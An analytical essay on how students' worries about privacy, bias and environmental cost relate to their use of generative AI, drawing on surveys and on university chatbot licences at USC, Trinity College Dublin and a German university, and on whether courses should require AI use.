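American figures also show that young people's feelings about AI have worsened while their use has grown. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, carried out in February and March 2026, that included school pupils, university students and people who had left education. Of these, 51% used generative AI at least weekly and 19% never used it. Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reports that weekly use rose 4 points from 2025. Over the same year, the share who agreed that AI makes them angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share it excites fell from 36% to 22%.

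Gallup's 3.6-point margin of error already allows for weighting. If the 2025 sample was about as precise, chance could easily produce the 4-point rise in use (1.5 standard errors) but is unlikely to explain the 9-point rise in anger (nearly four standard errors).

Anger seems to affect how often people use AI. Among people who never use it, 59% said it makes them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Anger among daily users barely changed over the year, so most of the rise in anger must have come from people who use AI less often or never, and they had less use to cut.

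Nearly two-thirds of the angry respondents still used AI at least once every few months. Of all respondents, 31% were angry. About 11% were angry non-users (59% of the 19% who were non-users), which leaves 20% who were angry and used AI.

Use could also have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out. During the same year, the share of pupils who could access AI tools from a school computer rose from 36% to 49%. Among pupils whose school had an AI policy, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Easier access would normally increase use, so some young people may have cut back while others started.

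Gallup links the anger to fears for learning, creativity and jobs, but it did not ask people what they were angry about, and it doesn't mention privacy or the environment. The survey is therefore better evidence about negative feelings in general than about concern over privacy, bias or environmental cost.

The Next Web's *The student “AI revolt” is mostly a myth* (2026) disputes that there is a backlash, using a three-year survey of business students at one school in Washington. Regular AI use had become normal there, and students mainly wanted to be taught to use it well. Business students are probably among the keenest on AI, but the pupils Gallup surveyed also had practical reasons to keep using it. More than half (52%) thought they would need to know how to use AI in further study, up from 47% a year earlier.

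### Why worried students carry on

The best-known explanation is the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a systematic review of research on the theory, cites Dinev and Hart's 2006 version for online shopping, and researchers have since applied the theory to social networks. A student could therefore worry about privacy and still paste in an essay because they expect the help to outweigh the risk. Several findings fit this explanation. The computer science students observed by Nezhad and colleagues mostly decided what to share based on what the task needed, and British students' most common reasons for using AI are to improve the quality of their work (47%) and to save time (45%).

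The theory's weakness is that it can explain either choice after the fact. If a student pastes her essay into a chatbot, the benefit must have outweighed the risk, and if she doesn't, it must not have. To test the theory, researchers have to measure the benefit and risk students expect, then check whether these predict what students do.

People who say they worry about privacy often disclose data anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The correlation of −0.32 is evidence against the strongest version of the paradox, in which concern is unrelated to behaviour, at least for the decision to adopt AI. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (2025), a review of 179 studies of AI and other new technologies, argues that the relationship depends on the context. One reason is that using a chatbot and telling it things are separate decisions. In *From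 Access to Realized Affordances*, students who kept using generative AI changed what information they gave it, checked its answers against other sources, or reconsidered how much of their academic work to hand over. A survey that records only whether these students use AI would show no effect of their concern.

The calculus assumes that students choose freely, but some say they have little choice. In *Student Use of AI*, from the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada, students named heavy course loads among their reasons for using AI. One, who worked full time while taking 60% of a normal course load, wrote, "I hate having to rely on AI," and explained that there was no time to do everything from scratch. HEPI's figures offer some indirect support, as 12% of British students without paid work said they had no interest in using AI tools, a significantly higher share than in any group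 with jobs. Working students may use AI because they are short of time, but they may also come across it at work or want the skill for their careers.

Pressure from other students seems weaker when researchers ask about it directly. Only 14% of British students said they were more likely to use AI because others do, and the pooled coefficient for social influence, 0.21, is smaller than the one for usefulness. But people may not notice this pressure or may not like to admit it. *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* (Hale, 2026) reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could.

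A student can want AI banned and still use it. In a course that grades students partly against each other, a student might prefer that nobody use AI, but would lose marks by abstaining while classmates used it. Some British students complained in their comments that classmates who used AI were scoring higher. Students may also be unable to avoid AI in group work. In The University Times' *I Know I Shouldn’t Use It But I Still Do* (2026), a business student at Trinity College Dublin describes pleading with a group member not to copy and paste whatever ChatGPT produced.

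Students may also be resigned to AI, objecting to it but seeing no point in resisting. A researcher quoted in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) interprets Gallup's flat figures as "reticent acceptance". Walsh (2026), in an Education Week interview about the same survey, reports that students feel they have to know AI for study and work even if it angers them. In the UK, 68% of students agreed that people need to be able to use generative AI effectively to thrive today. These findings are consistent with resignation, but students who believe AI skills are essential may be happy to learn them. To identify resignation, a survey would have to ask whether students think their own choice makes any difference.

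Some of the nine students who tested the GPTFootprint browser extension said their own use was too small to matter to the environment. For short text prompts, they were largely right. This reasoning doesn't apply to privacy, because the student who shares the data, or someone named in it, suffers the consequences. If this belief were the main reason worried students kept using chatbots, environmental concern should reduce use less than privacy concern does. Comments from students who avoid AI don't suggest that it does.

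### Students who do not use AI

Students who choose not to use chatbots are rare in national samples but common at some colleges. St. Olaf, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, invited a random half of its students to take a survey in spring 2026, and 529 (34%) replied. In the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28% of respondents had never used a generative AI tool during the school year, 59% had used one rarely or sometimes, and 13% often or very often.

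Overall, 28% of respondents never used AI. The share was 49% in interdisciplinary programmes, 48% in the humanities, 39% in the fine arts, 26% in the social sciences and 21% in the natural sciences and mathematics. Two-thirds of the students invited did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so 28% could be too high for the college as a whole.

Humanities students also stood out in a spring 2026 survey of undergraduates, 84% of whom used generative AI at least weekly. *Research paper* (2026), a blog post about the results, raises the possibility of expressive responding, in which people answer a survey to declare a position instead of describing what they do. A literature student who disapproves of AI might tick "never" even after using it twice. Students in subjects where lecturers expect them to avoid AI have more reason to do this.

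St. Olaf College's *2026 NSSE Shorts* (2026) summarises comments from 374 of the respondents on why they did or didn't use AI for learning. A comment could raise several subjects.

| Subject of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Loss of learning | 48% |
| Academic dishonesty | 32% |
| Environmental impact | 28% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 17% |
| Lack of regulation or guidance | 9% |
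| Exploitation of vulnerable people, or biased results | 7% |

The reasons in the table come from users as well as non-users, since only 34% of the people who commented never used AI. Based on the published percentages, about 127 of the 148 non-users left a comment (86%), compared with about 247 of the 381 users (65%), so the table overrepresents non-users.

Students raised the environment unprompted in more than a quarter of comments. The category that included bias reached only 7%, and privacy had no category of its own, though one student mentioned how companies treat users' data. On HEPI's list, however, bias was the most common of the three worries. Students seem to select bias when it is listed but seldom raise it themselves, perhaps because they rarely see it happen.

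Some comments also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of one worry. One student who avoids AI wrote that they felt no need for it and that it would be "extremely unnecessary for me to contribute to that waste". This student might avoid AI even without the environmental concern, since they had another reason not to use it.

The college classed 87 comments as strongly negative about generative AI, but about a quarter of the students who wrote them had used it rarely or sometimes that year. The college suggests that these students may have formed their views later or had to use AI for coursework.

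Students at UBC gave similar reasons for avoiding AI. They worried that it would harm their learning and creativity, objected to the environmental impact of training and running large models, and felt that using it was cheating. Their ethical objections included privacy violations and the use of artists' and authors' work without permission. UBC does not report how many students gave each reason. In an earlier round of its survey, 22% of students had never used generative AI for their learning, and 61% used it at least weekly.

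### Weaknesses of the surveys

Nearly all of these studies surveyed each student once, so they can show that worried students use AI less, but not whether the worry came first. Gallup found more anger about AI among non-users than daily users. This could be because anger keeps people away from AI, because using AI makes people less angry, or because something else, such as studying art, affects both. Regular use doesn't simply make people like AI more, since the share of daily users who felt excited about it fell by 18 points in a year.

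Opposing effects could also cancel out. If worry reduces use, but regular users learn about more things to worry about, a survey might find no link between worry and use even though both effects are real. This could explain some of the disagreement among the early studies.

Most acceptance models also predict intention. The pooled coefficient of 0.52 for the path from intention to actual use is fairly strong, but if it were a simple correlation, intention would account for only about 27% of the variation in use. Even that figure depends on students reporting their own use, usually in the same sitting as their intention. A student who has just ticked "I plan to use AI regularly" may feel some pressure to report use that matches.

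Some surveys leave out the people whom concern has affected most, those who stopped using AI because of it. *Prevalence, Devices Used, Reasons for Use, Trust, Barriers, and Challenges* (2025) reports on a survey of 532 students at a state-funded university in the Philippines. The survey asked about barriers and concerns, but only users of generative AI could take part.

Leaving out non-users also weakens the correlation among the people who remain. If a selection rule reduces the spread of adoption to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation *r* becomes

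*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²).

Gallup found that 19% of young Americans never use AI. If AI use follows a bell curve, excluding these non-users, roughly the lowest fifth, cuts its standard deviation by about 24%. A true correlation of −0.32 between concern and use would then appear as −0.25, and the share of variance in use that concern accounts for would fall from 10% to 6%.

Better evidence would come from following the same students over time, with records of their prompts. For example, researchers who had asked a group of students about privacy before the September 2026 reports that contractors were reading ChatGPT conversations could ask them to share dated counts of their prompts from before and after the news. If concern reduces use, the students who had said they were worried should have cut back more than the others. Comparing the change in the two groups would also account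 for the start of term, when almost every student's use goes up.

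## Campus chatbots and the option not to use AI

Students can't change a chatbot company's terms or decide how their courses use AI, but universities can supply a chatbot with better privacy terms than a free account and let students finish a course without using AI. Many universities have supplied such a chatbot, but very few have promised that students can opt out of AI in their courses.

### A campus chatbot and ChatGPT compared

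*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* surveyed 526 students and employees of a large German public university between March and May 2025. The university had launched its own chatbot at the end of 2024. The chatbot offered several models, and its default was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also ran ChatGPT at the time.

Of the 526 respondents, 217 used only ChatGPT at least once a month, 70 only the campus chatbot, 116 both and 123 neither. The main results come from the 116 who used both. They rated the two chatbots on the same statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

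| Average score | Campus chatbot | ChatGPT | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | below 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | below 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| False answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | below 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Energy-conscious use | 2.33 | 2.22 | 0.03 | 0.0167 |
| Caution about false answers | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.19 | – |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The researchers tested six hypotheses, so they applied Holm's correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares each with a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083, and loosens at each step. Once a result misses its threshold, it and every weaker result count as not significant.

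If the differences between people's two scores follow a bell curve, about seven in eight were less worried about privacy with the campus chatbot than with ChatGPT.

The researchers had expected people to use the campus chatbot more carefully because it displayed the percentage of their monthly token allowance that remained. However, the difference in energy-conscious use between the two chatbots was not statistically significant after correction. The gap was only 0.11 points, and both scores were well below the middle of the scale, so most people gave little thought to energy with either chatbot. A shrinking allowance gives users a reason to ration prompts near the end of the month, but no information about electricity.

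The 70 people who used only the campus chatbot reported more energy-conscious use than the 217 who used only ChatGPT (2.88 against 2.19), and the difference was significant. However, people who care about energy may have been more likely to choose the campus chatbot in the first place.

### The protections and the logo

The campus chatbot had privacy advantages. The university excluded chats from model training, collected little data and processed it only within the EU. OpenAI's models ran in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden, and a German provider hosted the others. People could reach the chatbot only through the university's network. By contrast, 87% of the dual users had ChatGPT's free plan, where OpenAI trains its models on chats by default.

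The interface also carried the university's name, logo and colours, which don't protect anything but may make people feel safer. Every user got both the protections and this branding, so the survey can't show which of them reduced the worry. Separating the two would take an experiment that gave all users the same protections but showed only some of them the branding.

Some of the other results suggest that appearance played a part. The researchers tested what people knew about the campus chatbot with five true-or-false statements, such as the false claim that the university had trained the models itself. The predicted privacy gap was 1.23 points for someone who got all five wrong and almost exactly the same for someone who got them all right. If the real protections were the main reason for the gap, it should have been bigger for better-informed people. This is only a hint, because a person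 could know that the university excludes chats from training and still get the other questions wrong.

Dual users noticed fewer false answers from the campus chatbot than from ChatGPT, although its default model was the one behind ChatGPT. When the researchers put 50 trick questions to each, the campus chatbot got 25 wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the campus chatbot was not necessarily worse, but there is no sign that it was better. Users may have been less alert to mistakes because the campus chatbot lacked the warning that ChatGPT shows below the text box. If presentation can make a model seem more accurate, it can probably also make one seem more private.

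The survey always asked about the campus chatbot first, which may have widened the gaps because people then rated ChatGPT with the alternative in mind. People who used both were more worried about ChatGPT's privacy than people who used only ChatGPT (3.61 against 3.17). They may have turned to the campus chatbot because they were already worried, or ChatGPT may have looked worse by comparison.

### How far the result applies to students

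Only 22 of the dual users (19%) were students, compared with half of the whole sample. Research staff made up 45% and administrative staff 30%. Employees have unpublished results and personnel files to protect, so they may care more than undergraduates about a university's data terms. Students, unlike most employees, also fear that the university will search their chats for evidence of cheating, and a university logo could make that fear worse. The privacy questions covered third parties reading conversations, but the combined score doesn't show whether students had their own university in mind.

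Supplying a campus chatbot did not stop people from using ChatGPT either. Of the 186 people who used the campus chatbot regularly, 116 (62%) also used ChatGPT at least once a month. They used the campus chatbot mostly for study and work, and ChatGPT for private matters as well. The campus chatbot's better terms did not cover their ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers did not ask about bias, and there is little reason to expect a campus chatbot to reduce it. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gives English learners more comments on spelling, and this would presumably carry over because the university had not retrained the models. CSUSM Chronicle's *No, CSU College Students Should Not Use ChatGPT*, an opinion piece about California State University's $15 million contract with OpenAI, lists racial and gender bias among its objections, along with privacy and environmental harm.

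### The University of Southern California

A campus chatbot uses as much energy per prompt as the same model on a personal account, but the university is now the customer. Students who object to the environmental impact can therefore complain to the university.

In December 2025, the University of Southern California (USC, 2025) announced that all its students and employees would get ChatGPT Edu. The reasons it gave included equitable access and experience of the technology's "power and its limitations". The service costs $3.1 million a year for 80,000 users, according to the Daily Trojan's *USC’s ChatGPT Edu subscription costs $3.1 million per year, provost says* (2026). The provost said the price included data privacy that individual subscriptions did not.

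USC promises users that OpenAI will not train on their chats and that the university will not monitor them, according to *Faculty criticize USC’s OpenAI partnership* in the student newspaper, the Daily Trojan. The promise not to monitor chats depends on university policy, because the owner of a ChatGPT Edu workspace can give staff access to messages.

USC gave conflicting advice about what users could enter into ChatGPT Edu. Its new policy allowed internal data, such as student ID numbers, but its web page advised users never to enter real names or IDs. An associate chief information officer told the Academic Senate that only the university's Microsoft Copilot subscription was suitable for student IDs. In a USC survey with about 1,000 responses, people asked for clearer policies and training on the rollout (Daily Trojan's *Many concerned on AI in education, USC survey finds* (2026)).

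By autumn 2026 the argument had moved to the environment. On 9 September the Daily Trojan ran a piece on the university's lack of transparency over AI sustainability data. In the blog post *The AI Conversation We're All Having* (Ahuja, 2026), Allison Agsten, who directs USC's climate journalism centre, wrote that students had wondered aloud about the licence's environmental impact. Angelina Silvestri, a master's student who contributed to the post, uses AI tools every day and admitted that she "has not meaningfully changed her behavior" despite what she knows. At Stanford, *AI use comes with a cost* (Kang, 2026) likewise called on the university to be open about the costs of its AI use.

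The likely environmental impact depends on how people use the licence. If all 80,000 users sent 1,217 short prompts each a year, together they would use as much electricity as 13 two-person flats. About 40,000 people were already using ChatGPT each month with a USC email address before the launch, so the licence itself might account for half of that electricity or less. A student columnist at Cal Poly similarly argued in Mustang News that California State's licence probably added little direct damage because many students already used ChatGPT. The columnist objected mainly to the message the licence sent.

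One agent task a week for every user would bring the total to about 300 flats. USC's price also includes credits for "deeper research". Subscriptions at $2.50 per user per month come to $2.4 million, so the credits apparently cost about $0.7 million. Research tasks can involve many more steps than a short answer, but the price does not show how many such tasks people run. Only USC and OpenAI could supply that number, so the demand for data is reasonable even if the total turns out to be small.

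USC's climate target would not have covered its chatbot's emissions in any case. Greenhouse gas accounts divide an organisation's emissions into three scopes. Scope one is what it emits directly, scope two comes from the energy it buys, and scope three covers the rest of its supply chain, including a contractor's data centres. USC's goal for the 2025 fiscal year was climate neutrality in the first two scopes, plus offsets for construction, according to the Daily Trojan's *USC weighs carbon offsets and sustainability progress amid budget constraints*.

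At the January 2026 meeting where faculty asked about the price of ChatGPT Edu, USC's chief sustainability officer said the university would not buy a substantial quantity of carbon offsets for fiscal year 2025 because of budget constraints. That fiscal year ended before the licence began, so the offsets would not have covered the chatbot's emissions. Critics could still fairly ask why the university had $3.1 million for the licence but not enough for the offsets.

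### Trinity College Dublin

Trinity College Dublin gives all students and staff Microsoft Copilot Chat. According to its *College Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Generative AI*, issued in June 2026, users who sign in with a Trinity account see a green shield, and Microsoft encrypts their prompts and does not store them or train on them. The statement also forbids staff to upload students' work to third-party AI tools.

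Trinity's statement is much vaguer on energy. It acknowledges that AI systems can use significant amounts of energy and tells staff and students that this "should be considered" alongside Trinity's sustainability policies, but it gives no figures, limits or advice on which uses to avoid. *Green GenAI?* (2026), by the deputy climate editor of the student newspaper The University Times, compares the statement with Trinity's Sustainability Strategy and describes the environmental impacts of generative AI as significant but often overlooked.

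The missing numbers for short text prompts would probably be low, as they were for USC. The policy's vagueness matters more to anyone trying to follow it. If a student is told to consider energy use, but not that a video takes hundreds of times as much energy as a short answer, they may skip a useful explanation and generate the video.

A group of Trinity lecturers wrote in The Irish Times (2025) that they deliberately avoided generative AI in their own work because of what they had learned about its educational, social, environmental and economic impacts. Trinity considers a ban impossible because the tools are now part of everyday devices, but its schools may prohibit AI in assessed work.

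### Environmental terms in contracts

Universities negotiate hard over price. OpenAI first offered USC 5,500 subscriptions for $1.5 million a year, or about $273 each, and they settled on $30 each. A buyer with that much influence could also ask for regular reports on the electricity use, water use and carbon emissions from its users' prompts, or for the smallest suitable model to be the default.

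Published examples of such terms are hard to find. When a student newspaper asked California State University about sustainability, a spokesperson cited efficient data centres, renewable energy and sustainable procurement, but mentioned no obligation on OpenAI (The Lutrinae's *Cheating on your homework is killing the environment* (2025)). Companies' overall reports are not a substitute, because a university cannot work out its own share of emissions from a company-wide total. In Times Higher Education's *Is universities' AI embrace undermining their net-zero targets?*, Jonatan Pinkse of King's College London pointed to one such report, in which Google's emissions rose 18% in a year.

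Universities could also run their own chatbots. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges in the state are setting up data centres and building alternatives to ChatGPT. The University of California is discussing an expansion of these projects. It has no single AI product for all its campuses, according to *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026).

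Prompts sent to a university's own machines don't have to reach a chatbot company. The electricity would also appear on the university's bill and count towards its scope two emissions, so it would be much harder to overlook. However, large providers save energy by processing many requests at once, and a campus system with few users at any moment might use more energy per reply. A university could therefore gain privacy and better records but cause greater environmental harm.

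### Whether courses should require AI

A better contract does not help students who would rather not use a chatbot at all. The University of Bristol advises that courses should not assume or require AI use. Its *Our Key Messages* also encourages staff to try "playful and experimental use of generative AI with students" where it suits their teaching. These positions are compatible if students can decline to take part without losing marks.

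Purdue University in Indiana has announced an AI competency requirement for graduation, starting in 2026. The chair of USC's AI committee cited Purdue when he ruled out any mandate in undergraduate education, saying, "That's not the way USC works." AI tools are optional at USC, and instructors may prohibit them.

Supporters of required AI training have a good argument about fairness. If training is voluntary, the students who already use AI confidently are the most likely to take it, and the others may graduate at a disadvantage. The University of Bristol's *University guidance on Generative AI in Education* describes responsible use of AI as foundational to equipping graduates with skills for the future. Most British students agree that people need to use AI well to thrive.

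The strength of this argument depends on what the skill involves. Trinity tells its staff and students that anyone who can phrase a question can use generative AI. If so, a compulsory lesson in typing prompts would add little. Checking an answer is harder, but students can learn to do that without sending any prompts. If a lecturer asked Ines's history class to get a chatbot's account of a treaty and correct it against the sources, a classmate who refuses to use chatbots could correct an account printed by the lecturer and practise the same historical skills.

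Other skills are harder to learn on paper. An agent may take dozens of steps and go wrong at any of them, and a student who has only read transcripts will not have practised stepping in at the right moment. That practice matters more in some degrees than others. BILT, Bristol's teaching institute, quotes a student who told a computer scientist that their perspectives on AI would be "completely different" because the student studied languages. A software course could reasonably require students to direct an agent, if it said so before they enrolled. The same requirement would be much harder to justify in a literature course.

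Students' objections to required use also differ in strength. Skipping a few short prompts in a class exercise saves very little energy, so the environmental case for letting students decline is mainly that they may not want to support an industry they think is harmful, however small their own share of the harm. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a student who must open a personal account has to share data with the company. A campus chatbot weakens that objection but does not remove it for students who distrust the university.

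A graduation requirement could cover AI's environmental impacts and still leave students free not to use a chatbot. In *Ithaka S+R's Environmental AI Literacy Framework*, Baytas (2026) invited comments on a draft framework for including them in campus AI training. MIT Open Learning's *Addressing the climate blind spot in AI literacy* (2026) warns that universities that leave out these impacts could produce graduates who are fluent in AI but unprepared for its consequences.

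Few students seem to feel forced to use AI. In a survey at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, 85% of the 359 respondents felt little or no pressure to use it for their coursework, although teachers had encouraged 60% to do so (Brouet, 2026, *Students' love-hate relationship with AI*). Still, one student there who did not want to use AI because of its energy consumption feared taking much longer to understand the mathematics without it.

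To give students a real choice, a course that makes AI optional would also need to offer an equivalent task wherever it uses AI, provide staff help for students who don't ask a chatbot, and mark both groups fairly. Marking is the hardest part, because if AI improves the work, students who don't use it lose marks when both groups are ranked together, and if lecturers mark them more generously, students who use AI have reason to complain.

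University-wide guarantees of an AI-free route are hard to find. The closest example is in one school at Trinity College Dublin. Trinity generally permits AI unless a programme handbook says otherwise, but its School of Languages, Literatures and Cultural Studies bans AI in assessed work unless the module coordinator explicitly allows it (Trinity College Dublin's *GenAI Policy*, 2026). If students comply, this avoids the marking problem because everyone works under the same conditions. It does not guarantee an alternative when a coordinator builds AI into an assignment, and it does not cover what students use to prepare for class.
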